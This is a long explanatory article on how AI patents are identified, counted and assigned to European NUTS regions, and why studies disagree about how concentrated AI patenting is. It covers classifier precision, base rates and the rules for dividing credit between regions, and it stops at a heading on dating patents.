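# How concentrated AI patenting is in European regions, and why a few hubs lead

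## What AI patents and European regions are, and what is claimed about them

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for up to 20 years, in return for publishing how the invention works. An AI patent is a patent or patent application that a researcher has classified as concerning artificial intelligence (AI), which covers techniques such as machine learning, computer vision and speech recognition. Economists count AI patents by region to find out where in Europe the technology originates. Several have concluded that much of it comes from a few places, and the regions around Paris, Munich, Stockholm and Eindhoven recur in their lists. How far that conclusion holds depends a good deal on what a patent document contains and how statisticians divide Europe into regions.

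### What a patent document records

Statisticians reuse information that patent offices collect for legal purposes. The standard guide to this is the OECD's *Patent Statistics Manual* (2009). A patent document gives the names and addresses of the inventors and of the applicant, who will own the patent and is usually the inventors' employer. It describes the invention and sets out the claims, which define what the patent protects. It also includes technology codes, references to earlier patents and scientific papers, and several dates.

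In a hypothetical case, two engineers, one living in Eindhoven and the other in Munich, devise a method for spotting tumours in medical scans. Their employer, a Dutch company, files an application in the Netherlands on 1 March 2018. That day is the priority date, the date of the first filing anywhere in the world. In February 2019 the company files for the same invention at the European Patent Office and in the United States. The first application normally stays secret until it is published 18 months after the priority date, around 1 September 2019. A grant generally takes two to eight years, so the European patent would be granted between 2021 and 2027.

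A researcher who dated this invention by its grant could therefore be wrong by most of a decade. The priority year, here 2018, is better because, as the OECD notes, it is closest to the date of invention. The delay before publication also leaves the last years of any dataset incomplete.

The company has now filed three times for one invention. To avoid counting it three times, researchers group the filings into a patent family. The EPO's *Patent families* distinguishes a "simple" family, whose members cover the same technical content and share exactly the same priorities, from an "extended" family, whose members cover similar content. Other databases define families differently, so two correct counts of the same inventions can differ. *The Interplay Between AI and Technological Relatedness in Shaping Regional Innovation* (D'Alessandro, Santarelli and Vivarelli, 2026) counts families, while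 other teams count the applications or grants of a single office.

Examiners also attach codes from the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), a tree of technology classes with more than 650 branches at the four-character level. The tumour detector might receive G06T, for image processing, and A61B, for medical diagnosis. Buarque, Davies and colleagues (2019) point out in *OK Computer* that no single class is specific to AI, so identifying AI patents is itself a research task. When later patents cite the tumour detector, analysts count these "forward citations" as a rough sign of its influence.

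The region credited with a patent depends on whether it is counted by inventor or by applicant address, and the difference can be large. If an invention has one inventor in Eindhoven and one in Munich, counting by inventor credits half to each city, while counting by applicant credits all of it to the place where the company has its seat. *Owning the Intelligence* (Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues, 2025) attributes 1,186 AI patents to applicants in Ireland. Of these, 616 belong to Accenture, a consulting firm with its legal home in Dublin and staff all over the world.

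### The European Patent Office and its rule on software

The European Patent Office (EPO), established in 1977, examines applications on behalf of 39 countries, including non-EU members such as the United Kingdom and Switzerland. After a patent is granted, its owner can bring it into force country by country or, since 2023, request a single "unitary" patent covering many EU states. Most regional studies of Europe rely on EPO data, which is sensible because patent law and practice vary between offices. The OECD therefore recommends comparing patents from one office or one fixed set of offices. EPO data also include inventions from outside Europe, so researchers have to pick out the European ones by address. Of the 201,974 applications the EPO (2026) counted in 2025, almost 43% came from its member states.

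The EPO's *Artificial intelligence* page treats AI inventions as computer-implemented inventions. Article 52 of the European Patent Convention excludes computer programs "as such" from protection, and a program escapes this exclusion only if it has technical character. Under the examiners' guideline *3.6 Programs for computers*, it must produce a "further technical effect" when it runs, meaning an effect beyond the ordinary circulation of electric currents in the computer.

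The 2025 edition of the guideline *3.3 Mathematical methods* treats machine learning models and algorithms as abstract mathematics in themselves, whether or not they are trained on data. A claim to a method that uses a computer easily avoids the exclusion, but the algorithm itself adds to the invention's technical character only if it helps to solve a technical problem. A neural network that identifies irregular heartbeats in a heart monitor does this, as does software that classifies images by low-level features such as edges. Software that classifies text documents purely by their content does not, because the EPO regards that purpose as linguistic. According to EPO training material, merely finding an algorithm that performs a task is not enough either.

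Some AI work therefore never enters the data, or enters only as an application that is never granted. A company with an algorithm for sorting legal contracts by subject has much less reason to file than a maker of heart monitors with a comparable algorithm. This plausibly favours regions that build cars, medical devices and telecoms equipment over regions that write software for banks and law firms. Santarlasci and colleagues find that manufacturers hold almost half of the EU's AI patents, compared with about 23% worldwide. That is weak evidence that the rule has an effect, because their count includes grants from every patent office and Europe's mix of industries would produce the same pattern without the rule.

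### The regions, and the claim about them

The EU compares places across countries using a statistical map called NUTS, from the French for "nomenclature of territorial units for statistics". It has three levels, and each level adds a character to a region's code. For example, Germany is DE, the state of Bavaria is DE2 (NUTS-1), Oberbayern (Upper Bavaria), the part of the state that surrounds Munich, is DE21 (NUTS-2), and the city of Munich is DE212 (NUTS-3). The current map, in force since January 2024, has 244 NUTS-2 regions and 1,165 NUTS-3 regions, according to the European Commission.

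Most studies of AI patents use NUTS-2 regions. In principle, a NUTS-2 region has between 800,000 and 3 million inhabitants, but the boundaries also follow existing administrative borders, as Heiden explains in *Nomenclature of Territorial Statistical Units (NUTS) in the European Union*. These borders often take precedence over the population range. Île-de-France, the region of Paris, is a single NUTS-2 region with some 12 million people, and Oberbayern has well over 4 million. Both would rank high in almost anything people produce, and a raw patent count doesn't adjust for population.

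The claim is that a small number of NUTS-2 regions hold a large share of Europe's AI patents, but estimates of that share vary widely. Buarque and colleagues estimate that the top tenth of regions held about 39% of AI patents from 1980 to 2013. Evgenidis, Fasianos and Papapanagiotou (2025), in *Can Public R&D Drive AI Innovation?*, put the figure at about 75% for 2003 to 2021. The leading regions hold a majority only in the second estimate. The two teams covered different years and identified AI patents by different methods, so the gap could reflect a real change in where AI patenting happens in Europe, a difference in counting, or both.

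### Europe's place in world AI patenting

Europe's leading regions hold the largest shares of a rather small European total. Santarlasci and colleagues collected the AI patents granted worldwide between 2010 and 2023 and assigned each to its applicant's country. The table gives their patent counts and citation shares for the five largest areas. The last column divides the forward citations in their data by the number of patents.

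| Area | AI patents granted, 2010–2023 | Share of world forward citations | Citations per patent (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 220,463 | 27% | 3 |
| United States | 80,371 | 47% | 14 |
| South Korea | 38,054 | 5% | 3 |
| Japan | 36,436 | 9% | 6 |
| European Union | 16,689 | 5% | 7 |

China comes first by volume and the United States by influence. The EU holds about 4% of the patents in the sample. China's lead in volume has grown since: it received 74.2% of the AI patents granted in 2024, against 12.1% for the United States, according to Stanford figures reported by ciw.news in *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.*

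Patent counts can overstate influence. About nine in ten citations to Chinese AI patents come from other Chinese patents, which suggests that their influence is largely confined to China. EU patents do better per patent than South Korean or Japanese ones. Santarlasci and colleagues see this as a possible sign of quality, but warn that the usual indicators of patent quality agree poorly with one another. However, EU patents cite American AI patents almost three times as often as they cite other EU ones.

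At the EPO, by contrast, applicants from the office's 39 member states filed 36% of AI-related applications in 2024, compared with 28% from the United States, according to EU Reporter. This must be partly because companies tend to file where they sell, and European companies sell in Europe. But the European share fell in 2025, when AI applications rose by 9.5% overall and by only 2.6% from European applicants, according to the EPO's *Demand for European patents in 2025 exceeded 200 000 for first time*.

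AI patenting is concentrated even at the country level. In the data of Santarlasci and colleagues, Germany alone holds 42% of the EU's AI patents, and with France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland the share passes 80%. The EU's 16,689 grants, if spread evenly over 14 years and 244 regions, would come to fewer than five per region per year. With numbers this small, one busy corporate laboratory can make a region prominent, and the region can lose that prominence if the laboratory moves.

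### What patent counts leave out

Evgenidis and colleagues give the usual defence of using patents to measure innovation, and it is a reasonable one. Examiners check every granted patent for novelty, and the records go back decades and cover every region. The alternatives are worse, because few firms record how much revenue an innovation brings in, and surveys depend on what each respondent thinks an innovation is. But a patent count includes only the inventions that somebody chose to patent, and people differ in what they choose to patent.

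Many companies keep their inventions secret instead of patenting them. In a 1994 survey of American firms that the OECD cites, companies applied for patents on 52% of their new products but only 33% of their new processes, and they rated secrecy and being first to market as the best protection for new products. The survey long predates modern AI, but a method for training a model looks much more like a process than a product. It runs on the company's own machines, where competitors cannot inspect it, and a patent would disclose it to them.

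Patenting habits also vary by industry. Applicants whom the EPO surveyed in 2006 patented about half of their inventions overall, but around 70% in audio, video, media and electronics and only about 25% in biotechnology and organic chemistry. Electronics firms sometimes file many applications on small variations of one invention, to deter rivals and to have something to trade in licensing talks. The OECD manual calls this "patent flooding". Small firms struggle with the cost of filing. A region with one large electronics company will therefore tend to show more patents than an equally inventive region with fifty start-ups.

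Patents vary enormously in value. A 2005 survey found that owners made no industrial or commercial use of about 40% of the patents covered, and held nearly half of these unused patents mainly to block competitors. A simple count gives each unused patent the same weight as one behind a successful product.

Open research is probably the largest part of AI work that patent counts miss. Academics advance their careers by publishing papers, and under European rules an inventor who publishes first can rarely obtain a patent afterwards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Europe about 11% of the world's AI publications in 2024 and 19.5% of the citations to AI publications, compared with the EU's 4% or 5% of patents. The comparison is rough, since the years and areas differ and the database could not place 39% of the publications in any country. Europe also ranks higher than patent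 counts would suggest on GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, where users mark projects they like with stars. According to the same report, European AI projects had collected about 13 million stars by 2025, compared with 30 million for American projects and 9 million for Chinese ones.

Universities and other academic institutions produce 55% of Europe's AI publications, according to Stanford HAI. But educational institutions hold less than 3% of Europe's AI patents, compared with 18% worldwide, according to Santarlasci and colleagues. A city with a distinguished AI department but no large company to file for patents can therefore look almost empty on a map of AI patents.

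## Deciding which patents count as AI patents

G06N is the closest thing the CPC has to an AI class. It covers computing based on specific computational models, including machine learning. D'Alessandro and colleagues assembled a worldwide set of AI patent families, and only 14.6% of them had that code. The rest had codes for fields such as image processing, speech analysis, robotics and vehicle control, which also include many inventions unrelated to AI.

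Researchers therefore build a filter, a procedure that labels each patent in a database as AI or not AI. The filters used in the main regional studies of Europe label from 0.4% to 15% of patents as AI, so a region's count depends heavily on which filter the researcher chose.

### Keywords and classification codes

The simplest filter is a list of words and codes drawn up in advance. Buarque and colleagues took theirs from WIPO (2019), a report on AI patenting by the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) describes this list, which covers core techniques such as deep learning, functions such as vision and language, and fields of application such as health. Some entries are enough on their own to classify a patent as AI, while others count only when a certain code and a certain phrase occur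 together.

Buarque and colleagues searched the abstracts of more than 1.4 million European applications from 1980 to 2013 for the keywords on this list. They found 5,312 matches, fewer than four in a thousand, the earliest from 1987. A different list, by the economist Iain Cockburn and colleagues, matched about a third as many. Those patents also clustered in a few regions, so the main conclusion did not depend on which list they used.

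Totals also depend on which part of the document the researcher searches. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) looked for WIPO's phrases only in the titles of US patents, alongside the codes, and found 132,000 AI patents granted between 1976 and 2019. Hötte and colleagues also searched abstracts and claims, and found 159,000 in a period 14 years shorter. The two searches may have differed in other ways, but titles are short and often vague. A title search would miss a patent for a tumour detector titled "Method for analysing medical scans", even if its abstract described a neural network.

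Another variant drops the keywords altogether. Rusek, Kleszcz and Cabellos-Aparicio (2022), in *Bayesian inference of spatial and temporal relations in AI patents*, searched for 76 detailed CPC codes that the UK's Intellectual Property Office had picked out as AI. In shortened form, their query was:

`applicant country = (AT or BE or … or GB) and CPC = (G06N20 or G06N3/02 or G05D1/0088 or …) and published since 1 January 1990`

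G06N20 is the code for machine learning, G06N3/02 for neural networks, and G05D1/0088 for vehicles that make decisions autonomously. The query returned 10,759 patent families with applicants in the EU or the UK, up to September 2021. The results of a search like this depend on which codes the examiner assigns. The search would miss the tumour detector if it had only the broad codes G06T and A61B, but would find it if the examiner had added G06T2207/20084, the code for neural networks in image analysis.

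Rusek and colleagues preferred codes because keyword lists go out of date quickly. The UK office's keywords, published in 2019, already lacked "generative model" and "attention model". But codes go out of date too, because patent offices revise the classification. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) combines codes and keywords in a partly automated procedure that researchers can update to keep up with the vocabulary, which has changed a good deal since generative AI arrived.

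### A naive Bayes text classifier

A text classifier uses examples instead of a fixed list. Researchers label some patents by hand, and a program finds the words that distinguish the AI patents from the rest. Evgenidis and colleagues used this method on EPO patents. They counted a patent as AI if its main contribution, judging by the title and abstract, belonged to at least one of eight components: machine learning, AI hardware, natural language processing, speech recognition, computer vision, knowledge processing, planning and control, and evolutionary computation. The eight components come from earlier work at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). They labelled 2,064 patents by hand, 1,000 of them as AI.

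From these examples they selected the 105 words that gave the most information about whether a patent counted as AI. The strongest were "method", "data" and "image". Others included "algorithm", "learn", "network", "voice" and "pixel".

A naive Bayes classifier turns such words into a probability. It starts from the odds that a patent is AI before considering any words, and multiplies them by one ratio per word. The ratio is the share of AI patents that contain the word, divided by the share of other patents that contain it:

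odds of AI = starting odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

The method is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent. A patent that mentions pixels will probably also mention images, but the classifier counts the two words as separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "image" appears in 40% of the AI examples and 5% of the others, a ratio of 8, and that the ratios for "data" and "method" are 3 and 2. For a patent with all three words, these multiply to a combined ratio of 48. A classifier usually takes its starting odds from the training sample, which here is split almost evenly between AI and other patents, so the final odds are about 45 to 1, a probability of 98%. A patent on compressing photographs could easily contain all three words. If the starting odds were instead 1 to 49, meaning that 2% of patents are AI patents, the same words would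 give final odds of 48 to 49, a probability just under 50%.

The choice of examples is also a problem. About 50% of the AI examples concern computer vision, 35% speech recognition and 16% natural language processing. These shares add up to about 100%, so few or none of the examples can be mainly about the other five components, which include machine learning. A classifier trained on these examples will be good at identifying patents about pictures and sound, whether or not they involve AI.

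Evgenidis and colleagues trained the classifier on 60% of the examples and tested it on the other 825. They report that it was highly accurate at distinguishing AI from non-AI patents, but give no figures for the kinds of error it made. They then ran it on 1,371,864 patents from 2003 to 2021 with inventors in Europe, and it labelled 208,634 of them, or 15%, as AI. The share was already 14% in 2003, years before the boom in deep learning. That is high, even though speech recognition and machine vision already existed. The classifier would produce the same pattern if it consistently mislabelled some ordinary imaging, audio and telecoms patents as AI.

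### Patent landscaping with a language model

D'Alessandro and colleagues combined keywords, codes, citations and a classifier in a six-step procedure called automated patent landscaping. They used the titles and abstracts of nearly 14 million patent families from 1980 to 2021, each with at least one filing at the EPO, WIPO or the USPTO. They included US filings partly because the USPTO accepts software patents more readily than the EPO does.

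1. **Vocabulary.** They searched the scientific literature with 35 AI keywords and mined the resulting papers for more, which gave 221 terms. They marked some of these as highly specific to AI, such as "neural network" and "reinforcement learning". "Robot" and "quadcopter" also have this mark, because the team defined AI broadly enough to include robotics.
2. **Seed set.** They looked for patents with at least one highly specific term, and kept those whose other wording also pointed clearly to AI. This gave 17,902 filings to serve as positive examples.
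3. **Expansion.** They gathered patents with weaker keyword matches, patents linked to the seed set by citations, and patents with codes at least 50 times as common in the seed set as in the whole database. These close candidates came to 765,704 documents. Following the citations one step further added 5,396,694 distant candidates.
4. **Anti-seed set.** They drew 35,000 documents at random from the patents outside the expansion, to serve as negative examples.
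5. **Training.** They trained a classifier on both sets of examples, on top of BERT for Patents, a language model whose developers had pre-trained it on more than 100 million patent publications. BERT represents each word in the context of the words around it, so "network" can count differently in "neural network" and "mobile network".
6. **Pruning.** They ran the classifier on all the candidates. It kept 48% of the close ones and 8% of the distant ones, which together made up 509,590 AI patent families.

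The counts from the three regional studies are far apart even as shares of the patents each team searched.

| Study | Filter | Patents searched | Labelled AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buarque and colleagues | WIPO keywords and codes | About 1.4 million European applications, 1980–2013 | 5,312 | 0.4% |
| D’Alessandro and colleagues | Landscaping and BERT | Nearly 14 million families worldwide, 1980–2021 | 509,590 | About 4% |
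| Evgenidis and colleagues | Naive Bayes | 1,371,864 European patents, 2003–2021 | 208,634 | 15% |

Some of the spread reflects real growth in AI patenting, since the first dataset ends in 2013. But growth cannot explain why the naive Bayes classifier labelled 14% of patents as AI in 2003, a year all three studies cover.

### Precision, recall and the base-rate problem

Two measures describe a filter's errors. Precision is the share of the patents labelled AI that really are AI. Recall is the share of the real AI patents that the filter labels as AI. D’Alessandro and colleagues held back 7,936 of their examples from training and used them as a test:

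| | Labelled AI | Labelled not AI |
|---|---|---|
| Really AI (2,686) | 2,533 | 153 |
| Not AI (5,250) | 125 | 5,125 |

Precision is 2,533 divided by all 2,658 documents labelled AI, or 95.3%. Recall is 2,533 divided by all 2,686 real AI documents, or 94.3%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 94.8%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. A very cautious filter with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of only 18%, although the ordinary average of the two is 55%.

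The classifier also wrongly marked 125 of the test's 5,250 non-AI documents as AI, a false-positive rate of 2.4%. Even a rate this low can reduce precision considerably if AI patents are rare in the data.

Suppose that 2% of the 1,371,864 patents that Evgenidis and colleagues classified are truly AI, and that a filter finds all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the non-AI patents. The table compares the filter's results on all the patents and on a test sample of 825, which has the same proportions of AI and non-AI patents as the hand-labelled examples.

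| | Test sample | All patents |
|---|---|---|
| Truly AI | 400 | 27,437 |
| Not AI | 425 | 1,344,427 |
| Rightly labelled AI | 400 | 27,437 |
| Wrongly labelled AI | 21 | 67,221 |
| Accuracy (share of all labels that are right) | 97% | 95% |
| Precision | 95% | 29% |

The filter is the same in both columns. Applied to all the patents, it correctly identifies about 27,000 AI patents but also labels about 67,000 non-AI patents as AI, because there are so many more non-AI patents. Its accuracy on the test sample does not show this problem, since only about half of the patents there are non-AI. Evgenidis and colleagues balanced their examples to keep the classifier from favouring the larger class, which is sensible for training, but a balanced sample is a poor basis for estimating how many of the 208,634 patents are really AI. The illustration does not give the precision of their count, because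 the true share of AI patents could be well above 2% under their broad definition.

Accuracy can also be misleading when a sample is unbalanced. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, re-examined the classifier that the USPTO used for its AI patent dataset. Its accuracy was about 87%, but its precision was 40.5% and its recall 37.5%. Most patents in the sample were not AI patents, so a program that labelled every patent "not AI" would also have had an accuracy above 80%.

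The base rate also affects D'Alessandro and colleagues' much better classifier. About a third of their test documents were AI, but the share must be far lower among the 5.4 million distant candidates. If the error rates from the test held there, about 120,000 of the 413,585 distant candidates the classifier kept would be false positives, a precision of about 71%. Precision for close and distant candidates together would be about 83%, respectable but well short of 95%.

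The true figure may be lower because the test was easy. The positive examples were patents full of AI terms, and the negative examples came from outside the landscape. D'Alessandro and colleagues acknowledge that borderline patents are rare in their training data and that the classifier may be less accurate on them, but many of the candidates it had to sort are borderline. Fang and colleagues' replacement for the USPTO classifier reached 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall, but they too tested it on ready-made positive and negative examples.

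Methods for identifying AI patents do less well on harder tests. When Pairolero, Toole and colleagues (2025) updated the USPTO dataset, they compared the old and new methods on patents where the two disagreed. The new method had a precision of 68% and a recall of 79%, against 50% and 21% for the old one. Even so, about a third of the disputed patents that the new method labelled AI were not AI patents.

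### Broad or narrow

Even a filter that made no mistakes would depend on how AI is defined, and definitions differ widely. Hötte and colleagues applied four filters to the same US patents, granted between 1990 and 2019. A keyword list aimed at recent techniques found 54,000 AI patents, the WIPO list 159,000, a search for patents that cite AI research papers 178,000, and the USPTO classifier 595,000. Together the filters found 732,000 patents, but only 1.37% of these were in all four sets. In the 2010s, the keyword set grew more than three times as fast as the USPTO set.

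The best argument for a broad filter is that the vocabulary of AI keeps changing. Evgenidis and colleagues describe a shift from rule-based expert systems to machine learning and deep learning, then to generative AI. A list of today's terms will miss older inventions that did similar things under other names, which lowers recall and exaggerates growth. Broad filters also include applications in cars and hospitals, which are a large part of what regional governments hope to attract. They also give statisticians more data. Buarque and colleagues had only 5,312 patents across 230 regions and more than three decades, and most regions had none.

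A method that labels more patents as AI does not necessarily find more of the real AI patents. Evgenidis and colleagues say that their method was bound to find more patents than keyword searches, and cite the USPTO classifier, which found almost nine times as many as a keyword list. According to Fang and colleagues, that classifier missed more than 60% of the real AI patents, and most of the patents it labelled as AI were not AI patents.

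The argument for a narrow filter is that it wrongly labels fewer patents as AI, which is particularly important when comparing regions. If a filter misses half of the AI patents in every region, a region with 10% of Europe's AI patents still has 10% of those the filter finds. Wrongly labelled patents distort these shares because they come from particular industries, which are concentrated in particular places. For example, a filter that mistakes ordinary telecoms patents for AI will make a telecoms city look like an AI hub.

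Evgenidis and colleagues' classifier may also have mislabelled some ordinary patents as AI in Stockholm, the home of the telecoms company Ericsson, because "method", "data" and "network" are everyday words in telecoms patents. It labels 35% of the region's patents as AI, compared with 8% in Stuttgart, which is known for cars. Stockholm ranks third among regions in their study but fifteenth in that of Buarque and colleagues. Some of that difference could be real, since the studies cover different periods and telecoms engineers do use AI.

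A narrow filter is therefore safer for regional shares, as long as it leaves enough patents to count and its misses are spread fairly evenly. The misses can be uneven, however. Evgenidis and colleagues dropped patents without an English abstract, about 7% of those they had at that stage, which probably removed more patents from French- and German-speaking regions than from others. A keyword filter may also miss more patents in industries that describe AI in their own jargon.

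The finding that AI patenting is concentrated seems to depend less on the choice of filter than the rankings do. In Hötte and colleagues' data, a few leading firms dominated AI patenting under all four filters, while the order of the firms below them changed from one filter to the next. The data covered firms with US patents, so the result applies to European regions only by analogy.

### Checks to ask for

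A reader should first check how a study defines AI and whether that definition includes borderline cases such as industrial robots, drones and digital cameras. The share of patents labelled AI in an early year is a quick test of whether the study's filter follows its definition.

The most useful figure is precision on the data that the researchers classified. To estimate it, they can draw 200 patents at random from those labelled AI and have someone who knows the field read them. If 140 are AI patents, precision is 70%, give or take about six percentage points. This check takes a few days and needs no new software, so researchers have little reason to leave it out.

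Recall is harder to check, because the missed patents are scattered among a large number of rejected ones. If 2% of patents are AI patents and the filter finds half of them, a reader would have to check 1,000 rejected patents to find about ten that the filter missed. Large language models could reduce this work. *Large Language Model Consensus and Corpus-Adaptive Topic Modeling* (2026) describes a system in which three models label each patent and the majority decides. According to the paper, however, a consensus cannot replace labels by human experts, because different models can make the same mistakes.

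A regional study should also break the checks down by region. A filter with 80% precision across Europe could have 95% in one region and 50% in another, which would make the ranking of the two unreliable. Researchers should repeat the analysis with a second filter, as Buarque and colleagues did, and publish both sets of regional counts so readers can see which hubs appear in both.

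## Assigning each patent to a region

After identifying the AI patents, researchers have to assign each one to a region, and many could reasonably go to several. Suppose a patent has five inventors: three in Oberbayern, one in neighbouring Schwaben and one in Stockholm. The company that owns it is based in Paris. Depending on the study's rules, the patent counts for Oberbayern alone, for Île-de-France alone, or for all three of the inventors' regions.

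### The inventors' addresses or the owner's

Counting by the applicant's address credits the whole patent to Île-de-France, although none of the inventors lives there. This method is right for finding out who controls a technology, but the OECD recommends using the inventors' addresses to find out where people invent it.

Counting patents by applicant and by inventor gives systematically different results. In the OECD's comparison of applications to the EPO, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Finland had more patents by applicant, because companies based there own many inventions made abroad. Luxembourg's share was twice as high by applicant as by inventor. Belgium, Hungary and the Czech Republic had more patents by inventor. Some multinationals also file through a subsidiary that specialises in patents, and tax can influence where they locate it. Researchers need ownership records from another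 source to trace such patents to the parent company.

A study can also use both addresses. The OECD's *Indicators of the Internationalisation of Science and Technology* (2009) defines foreign ownership of domestic inventions as the share of patents with at least one domestic inventor that also have a foreign applicant. The example patent would raise this figure for both Germany and Sweden. A region with many inventors and a high rate of foreign ownership has laboratories whose head offices are abroad.

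Inventors' addresses are also imperfect, because they can be either home or work addresses. According to the OECD manual, they are usually the laboratory's address, while Evgenidis and colleagues treat them as the inventor's residence. The inventor in Schwaben may well live in Augsburg and take the train to the same Munich laboratory as her three colleagues in Oberbayern. Commuters also cross national borders. An engineer at a company in Basel may live in France or Germany, and part of a Swiss laboratory's work then appears in the French or German figures. Where home addresses are used, commuting spreads patents outwards and makes a hub look somewhat smaller than it is.

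Researchers then have to turn the address into a region code. *The OECD REGPAT Database* (Maraut, Dernis and colleagues, 2008) describes how the OECD did this for its widely used database of patents by region. The OECD's program looks for a postcode and finds the matching NUTS-3 region in a table. If there is no postcode, or the postcode covers several regions, the program looks for a town name. When an address contains two town names, it uses the last one, so it assigns "12 rue de Versailles Paris" to Paris. It cannot place a name such as Châtillon without a postcode, because several French regions have a town with that name.

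The first version of the program placed about 98% of the addresses in EPO patents but only 72% of those in US patents, which rarely included postcodes. In US patents, it placed 52% of British addresses and 92% of Italian ones, so adding US filings could have missed far more patents from British regions than from Italian ones. D’Alessandro and colleagues use REGPAT for EPO and WIPO filings and a separate database, PatentsView, for US filings.

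### Dividing the credit

When a patent's inventors live in different regions, a study can count the patent fully in each region, divide it between the regions, or assign all of it to one. The table applies these rules to the example.

| Rule | Oberbayern | Schwaben | Stockholm | Île-de-France | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's address | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Inventors, full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
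| Inventors, fractional counting | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Inventors, majority rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Full counting credits a whole patent to each region where an inventor lives, so a patent with inventors in three regions is counted three times. This suits questions about collaboration, such as how many of Schwaben's patents have a co-inventor elsewhere, but it exaggerates the output of regions whose inventors often work with people in other regions. For comparing regions, Maraut and colleagues recommend fractional counting, which reflects each region's contribution and adds up to the true total.

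Evgenidis and colleagues assign each whole patent to the region where most of its inventors live or, if no region has a majority, to the region of the first-listed inventor. This rule is simple and counts every patent once, but it favours large regions. An inventor in a small region who joins a team from a large one will usually be in the minority, so the small region will usually get no credit for the patent.

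The size of this effect depends on how teams form. If 80% of the engineers in two neighbouring regions live in the larger one and form teams of five at random, the larger region has a majority in 94% of the teams. It therefore gets 94% of the patents under the majority rule, compared with 80% under fractional counting. If 60% of the engineers lived there, it would get 68% under the majority rule.

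Real teams are smaller and more local than this. Evgenidis and colleagues' data had only about 1.8 European inventors per patent before they matched addresses to regions. All the rules give the same result for a patent with one inventor. With two inventors in different regions there is no majority, so the assigned region depends on the order of the names. If that order were random, the results would on average match those of fractional counting. The majority rule therefore probably explains only a small part of the very high concentration they find.

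Incomplete teams may matter as much. When Evgenidis and colleagues matched addresses to regions, they lost 6% of their patents but 26% of their inventor records. If the missing records are inventors whose addresses they could not place, they assigned some patents based on a majority of only part of the team. In the example, if two of the three Oberbayern addresses had not been matched, each region would have had one inventor left, and the patent would have gone to the region of the inventor listed first.

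Evgenidis and colleagues removed inventors outside Europe from the data, so a patent with four inventors in California and one in Stockholm would apparently count entirely for Stockholm. Fractional counting across all five inventors would give Stockholm a fifth of the patent.

### Which filings to count

Suppose the Paris company files for its invention in France, at the EPO and in the United States. A study that counted every filing would triple each row of the table. D'Alessandro and colleagues avoid this by counting patent families, so the three filings count as one. Evgenidis and colleagues count only EPO applications, so they also count this invention once.

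If the company files only in France and the United States, the invention is missing from the EPO data but appears in D'Alessandro and colleagues' data, which also cover filings at WIPO and the USPTO. If the company files only in France, neither study includes the invention.

D'Alessandro and colleagues include US filings to capture software patents that the EPO might refuse. This should raise the counts of regions that specialise in software, whose patents EPO data probably undercount. But companies tend to file where they sell, so including US filings can also raise the counts of regions whose companies export to the United States or invest there, even if those regions are no more inventive than others.

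WIPO filings cover more inventions but have a different drawback, because many of those inventions turn out to be worth little. An international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which WIPO administers, lets a company postpone the cost of filing in each country for up to 30 months after the priority date. Companies that are unsure of an invention's value can file just in case, and many of these applications go no further.

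At the other extreme, the OECD's triadic families include only inventions for which the owner applied in both Europe and Japan and obtained a patent in the United States. Counting only these families removes the advantage of filing at home and excludes most low-value inventions, but it would leave very few AI patents in most European regions. Complete figures also take about three years from the priority date, compared with 18 months for PCT applications.

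### Where the boundaries run

The same patents can look more or less concentrated depending on how large the regions are and where their borders run. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem.

A hypothetical country has 20 districts and 100 AI patents. One city covers four of the districts, which have 16, 8, 6 and 6 patents. Each of the other 16 districts has 4. A statistician merges the districts into five regions of four, either keeping the city in one region or splitting it between regions.

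| Map | Share of the leading unit | Share of the top fifth of units |
|---|---|---|
| 20 districts | 16% | 36% |
| 5 regions, city in one region | 36% | 36% |
| 5 regions, city split between two | 30% | 30% |

Merging districts raised the leading unit's share, because the new region contains the old leader and its neighbours. The share of the top fifth stayed the same or fell. It cannot rise if every region contains the same number of districts, because the four districts in the top region cannot have more patents than the four districts with the most patents in the country. Studies at NUTS-3 will therefore tend to find a smaller share for the leading region and a larger share for the top tenth than studies of the same patents at NUTS-2.

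NUTS-2 boundaries divide Europe's cities very differently. Île-de-France includes both Paris and its suburbs, while London was divided into five NUTS-2 regions. Evgenidis and colleagues list Inner London – West among their leading regions but have no entry for London as a whole. Part of the gap between Paris and London in such a list comes from how the boundaries are drawn. The regions also vary widely in population. Île-de-France has some 400 times as many inhabitants as Åland, a Finnish archipelago of about 30,000 people, but each counts as one region when a study calculates the top tenth.

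The boundaries also change over time. Evgenidis and colleagues' list includes Southern and Eastern Ireland, an older region that contained both Dublin and Cork. Later versions of NUTS put the two cities in separate regions. D'Alessandro and colleagues divide Ireland differently because they use the 2021 version, with 302 regions in 34 countries.

Economists who prefer the smaller NUTS-3 regions argue that a large NUTS-2 region can contain districts with quite different industries and skills, which an average conceals. But commuting causes more errors at NUTS-3, because people cross the boundaries of small districts every day. Maraut and colleagues warn that people who work in one laboratory may live in several districts of the same city, and they suggest larger units for places such as Paris and London. Addresses are also harder to match to NUTS-3 regions. In their data, 14% of German addresses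 in EPO patents had a postcode that covered more than one NUTS-3 region.

The choice of NUTS level can change which region gets the example patent. Suppose the three inventors in Oberbayern live in the city of Munich, the surrounding district of Munich and the district of Starnberg. They are a majority at NUTS-2, but at NUTS-3 all five inventors live in different regions. Evgenidis and colleagues' rule then assigns the patent to the first-listed inventor's region, which could be Stockholm.

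The best safeguard is to run the analysis at both NUTS-3 and NUTS-2, because a statistical relationship that appears at both levels probably does not result from the choice of regional boundaries. But the share of patents held by the top regions depends on those boundaries and has no single correct value, so shares from two studies are comparable only if both used the same boundaries.

### Dates, and why recent years look low

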